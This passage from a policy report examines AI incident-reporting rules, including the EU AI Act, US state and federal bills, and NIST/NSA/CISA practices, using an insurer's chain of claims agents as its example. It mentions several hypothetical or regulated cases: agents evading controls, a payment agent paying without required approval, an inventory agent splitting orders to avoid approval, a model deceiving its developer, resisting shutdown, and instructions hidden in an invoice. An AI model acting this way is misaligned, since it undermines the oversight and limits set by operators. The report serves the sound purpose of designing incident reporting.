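Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), a bill before Congress would replace all three states' frontier laws with federal rules.

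In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It did not delay the duties for general-purpose models. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the postponed requirements, and Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* lists provisions without a later date as applying from 2 August 2026, so its date does not appear to have moved. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are among those postponed, so it probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

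Under the amendments, if the AI Office has exclusive responsibility for a high-risk system, the provider must report serious incidents to that office instead of a national authority.

Developers may sometimes report more than they have to. Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the AI Act may not have required a report that OpenAI submitted.

If the insurer caught a misread invoice before payment, none of these laws would require it to report the error. Article 73 covers only actual harm, and the EU's list of high-risk uses doesn't include systems that handle claims for broken fences, though it does include those that set prices for life or health insurance. The other laws put the duty on the model's developer. Even if the same model misread invoices at 50 insurers, its developer would have nothing to report unless the consequences were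 far more serious. A misread decimal point also falls outside the one kind of event that SB 53 covers even when nobody is harmed, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

Financial regulation comes closer to covering the insurer's situation. Under CPS 230, an Australian insurer must notify the regulator within 72 hours of an operational incident that is likely to have a material effect on its finances or critical operations. One blocked payment has no such effect, so the rule does not require the insurer to report it.

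### The practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable agents. The documents use "super intelligence", or SI, the US administration's current term for AI in general.

The practices introduce a new category, the "SI control incident", in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or its means of human oversight. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* distinguishes this from a cybersecurity incident because the source of the problem is the AI system rather than an attacker. A control near miss is an event that did not become an incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

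"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take the action. This excludes some of the failures a business is most likely to have:

| Event | Control incident? |
|---|---|
| The intake agent records $1,050 as $10,500 | No, because it made an error within its task |
| Instructions hidden in an invoice persuade the assessment agent to approve it | No, because an attacker instructed it |
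| The payment agent pays without the employee's approval it needs | Probably, if the sum is significant |
| A retailer's inventory agent splits an order into $9,999 purchases to avoid approval | Probably, because it evades a control |

These classifications are only an interpretation of the definition. The payment agent is hard to classify when it acts on another agent's message, "approved, pay today". The other agent is neither the operator nor an attacker, so the payment seems uninstructed. The same reasoning would apply to the "GO" message that one of OpenAI's agents sent to another during the July attack.

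The last three practices deal with reporting. An organisation should notify everyone whose systems its agents compromised and share timelines and transcripts with them. It should then meet its legal duties and voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to the AI centres at NIST and the NSA. Finally, it should tell the public what it can "as early as feasible", a phrase quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

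NIST sets standards and, like NASA, doesn't punish companies. But a company that reports to it needs to know who else may see the report, and an organisation outside the United States may hesitate to report its failures to an intelligence agency. The document also doesn't cover legal privilege. National Law Review therefore advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. After cyber attacks, investigations run this way have often produced no written report to share.

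In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga objects that the practices are written for laboratories. He counts about 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and says that about half reached an outside party. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of one breach. The practices do call for notifying outsiders, so the criticism is only partly fair. But he is right that they give little help to an outside organisation affected by an incident.

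MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST intends to update its general guidance on incident response and may add a part on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. A misread invoice would fit much better in that part than among control incidents. NIST also plans a community in which organisations exchange lessons. More than 400 people attended the May workshop behind these plans, where participants called for common report formats and for contracts that specify when a supplier must notify its customers (ExecutiveGov, *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*). For the insurer, a notification clause may be the quickest improvement because it needs no new law.

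### Federal proposals

Like the state laws, the bills before Congress mostly focus on developers. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers of designated models seven days to tell the Department of Commerce about events such as an attempt to resist shutdown. The department would have to notify congressional leaders of the most serious events within 48 hours, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would also require frontier developers to report safety incidents, but Saxena notes that companies that only use other firms' AI tools would have the lightest duties.

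Another bill would use the government's buying power to require large AI contractors to notify the Defense Department of acute national security risks within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026).

None of these bills had become law by mid-November 2026. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing uncertain under divided government (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

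In June 2026, the US president ordered federal agencies to establish an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse in voluntary cooperation with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure (summarised in Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). This is the closest thing to a federal body for sharing failures, but because it focuses on cybersecurity, it is unlikely to collect errors that involve no attack.

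The Future Society's proposed national database would include failures that organisations will not publish. Caroline Jeanmarie, who leads the organisation's US work on AI governance, told Bloomberg Government that companies should have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats from weapons of mass destruction. Reporting near misses and operational failures would be voluntary.

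### Compulsory, voluntary or both

Mandatory reporting brings in reports that companies would otherwise withhold. Manufacturers submit an estimated 90% of the reports in the central US database on medical products because the law requires it. Wei and Heim also cite a study in which consumers' identity-theft complaints fell by about 10% on average after states required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general. The threat of exposure may have led companies to improve their security.

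However, companies exploit gaps in a mandate. Some state laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then failed to report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. When rules were unclear about which safety documents car manufacturers had to hand over, some manufacturers denied that their defects concerned safety. A law that required reports of "significant AI errors" would let the insurer dismiss each misread invoice as insignificant.

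A clear mandate usually covers only severe harm, which is rare. In one hospital study, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Lowering the threshold to catch near misses would also bring in many trivial reports. If 101 insurers each reported 20 misread invoices a month, reading all 2,020 reports at half an hour each would take about seven full-time analysts. If each insurer instead sent one report per distinct cause, with a count of how often it occurred, and had three causes a month, one analyst could read all 303 reports.

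Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, recommend combining mandatory reporting with voluntary reports and reports from the public, with a common minimum format and an independent agency to investigate major incidents. Evidence from other industries supports combining channels, provided that the voluntary channel is separate from the mandatory one. If the two share a database, an organisation such as an insurer won't report its near misses, because the people who enforce mandatory reporting could see them.

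Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, objects that broad reporting requirements would burden companies, produce information of little use and encourage lawsuits. He prefers to focus on critical incidents. Jeanmarie replies that reporting reduces legal risk, because a company can show in court that it learned from known failures and made improvements. Her argument holds only for a company that fixes the failures it reports. Otherwise the report could help prove negligence, so a voluntary scheme needs legal protection to work well.

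Reporting is a particular burden for small organisations. The opinion article in Eurasia Review warns that only the largest laboratories may be able to meet a demanding standard, and suggests common templates and narrow disclosure rules. Having to report the same incident several times can be a greater burden than filling in the form. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap.

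A leak from a shared database could show attackers the weaknesses of many organisations at once. The database's operators could at first share details, such as an invoice layout that causes failures, only with members, then publish a general description once members have fixed the problem. Members could also report the kind of layout without attaching a customer's invoice.

Reports are of little use if nobody analyses them. Wei and Heim observe that AI still lacks agreed categories and methods of investigation, and experts who read the same agent logs often disagree about which step was at fault. A pool should therefore spend part of its budget on analysts who can call the reporter back, as NASA's do. It should also tell members what has changed because of their reports, or they may leave, as some railway companies did.

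On balance, the law should require reports of severe harm, including from deployers whose agents cause it, and leave near misses to a confidential scheme run by a body that is not a regulator. Insurers don't need to wait for the law or the scheme. A dozen of them could agree on a reporting form and pay a neutral body to collect the completed reports.

### The smallest useful report

People are more likely to report near misses if the form is short. *Maximizing Mishap Prevention Through Effective Near Miss Reporting* (2025), by the US research organisation CNA, recommends anonymity, freedom from blame and few fields to fill in. CNA based these recommendations on experts' views and did not test them against data, so it calls them only promising.

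For a failure between agents, eight fields are probably enough. The example below assumes that a payment limit stopped the insurer's $10,500 payment.

| Field | The insurer's entry |
|---|---|
| Task and layout | Property claims; three agents in a chain |
| Models and versions | Exact names, and the date of the last change |
| What went wrong, and where | The intake agent dropped a decimal point on a faint scan and recorded ten times the amount |
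| What the other agents did | The assessment agent accepted the figure without seeing the invoice |
| How it came to light | The payment limit; no earlier check reacted |
| Likely harm otherwise | A $9,450 overpayment |
| How often | Four found in 10,000 claims, 500 of which staff checked in full |
| Repair, and evidence that it works | The assessment agent now receives the invoice; it rejected the claim in 18 of 20 replays |

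The Eurasia Review article proposes a longer record for serious control incidents, covering the agent's tools, the evidence, any effects on third parties and the conditions for restarting. It also recommends separating what people observed from what they believe the agent intended. The short form should do the same, for example by recording that an agent "accepted the figure" rather than guessing that it "trusted the intake agent".

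The form leaves out the company's name, the customer's details and the full log. The insurer would keep the log in case an analyst has questions. Only the field for other agents' actions would be missing from a form for single agents. Readers can use it to tell whether the error could have spread through their own system.

Insurers could easily leave out the number of claims they checked, but a pool needs it to estimate a failure rate. If one insurer fully checks 500 claims and finds no failures, the rule of three puts its rate below about six in 1,000. Combining the counts of twenty such insurers would lower the bound to three in 10,000. Insurers can combine their counts only if their agents and claims are similar enough, so the form also asks for the layout and the model version.
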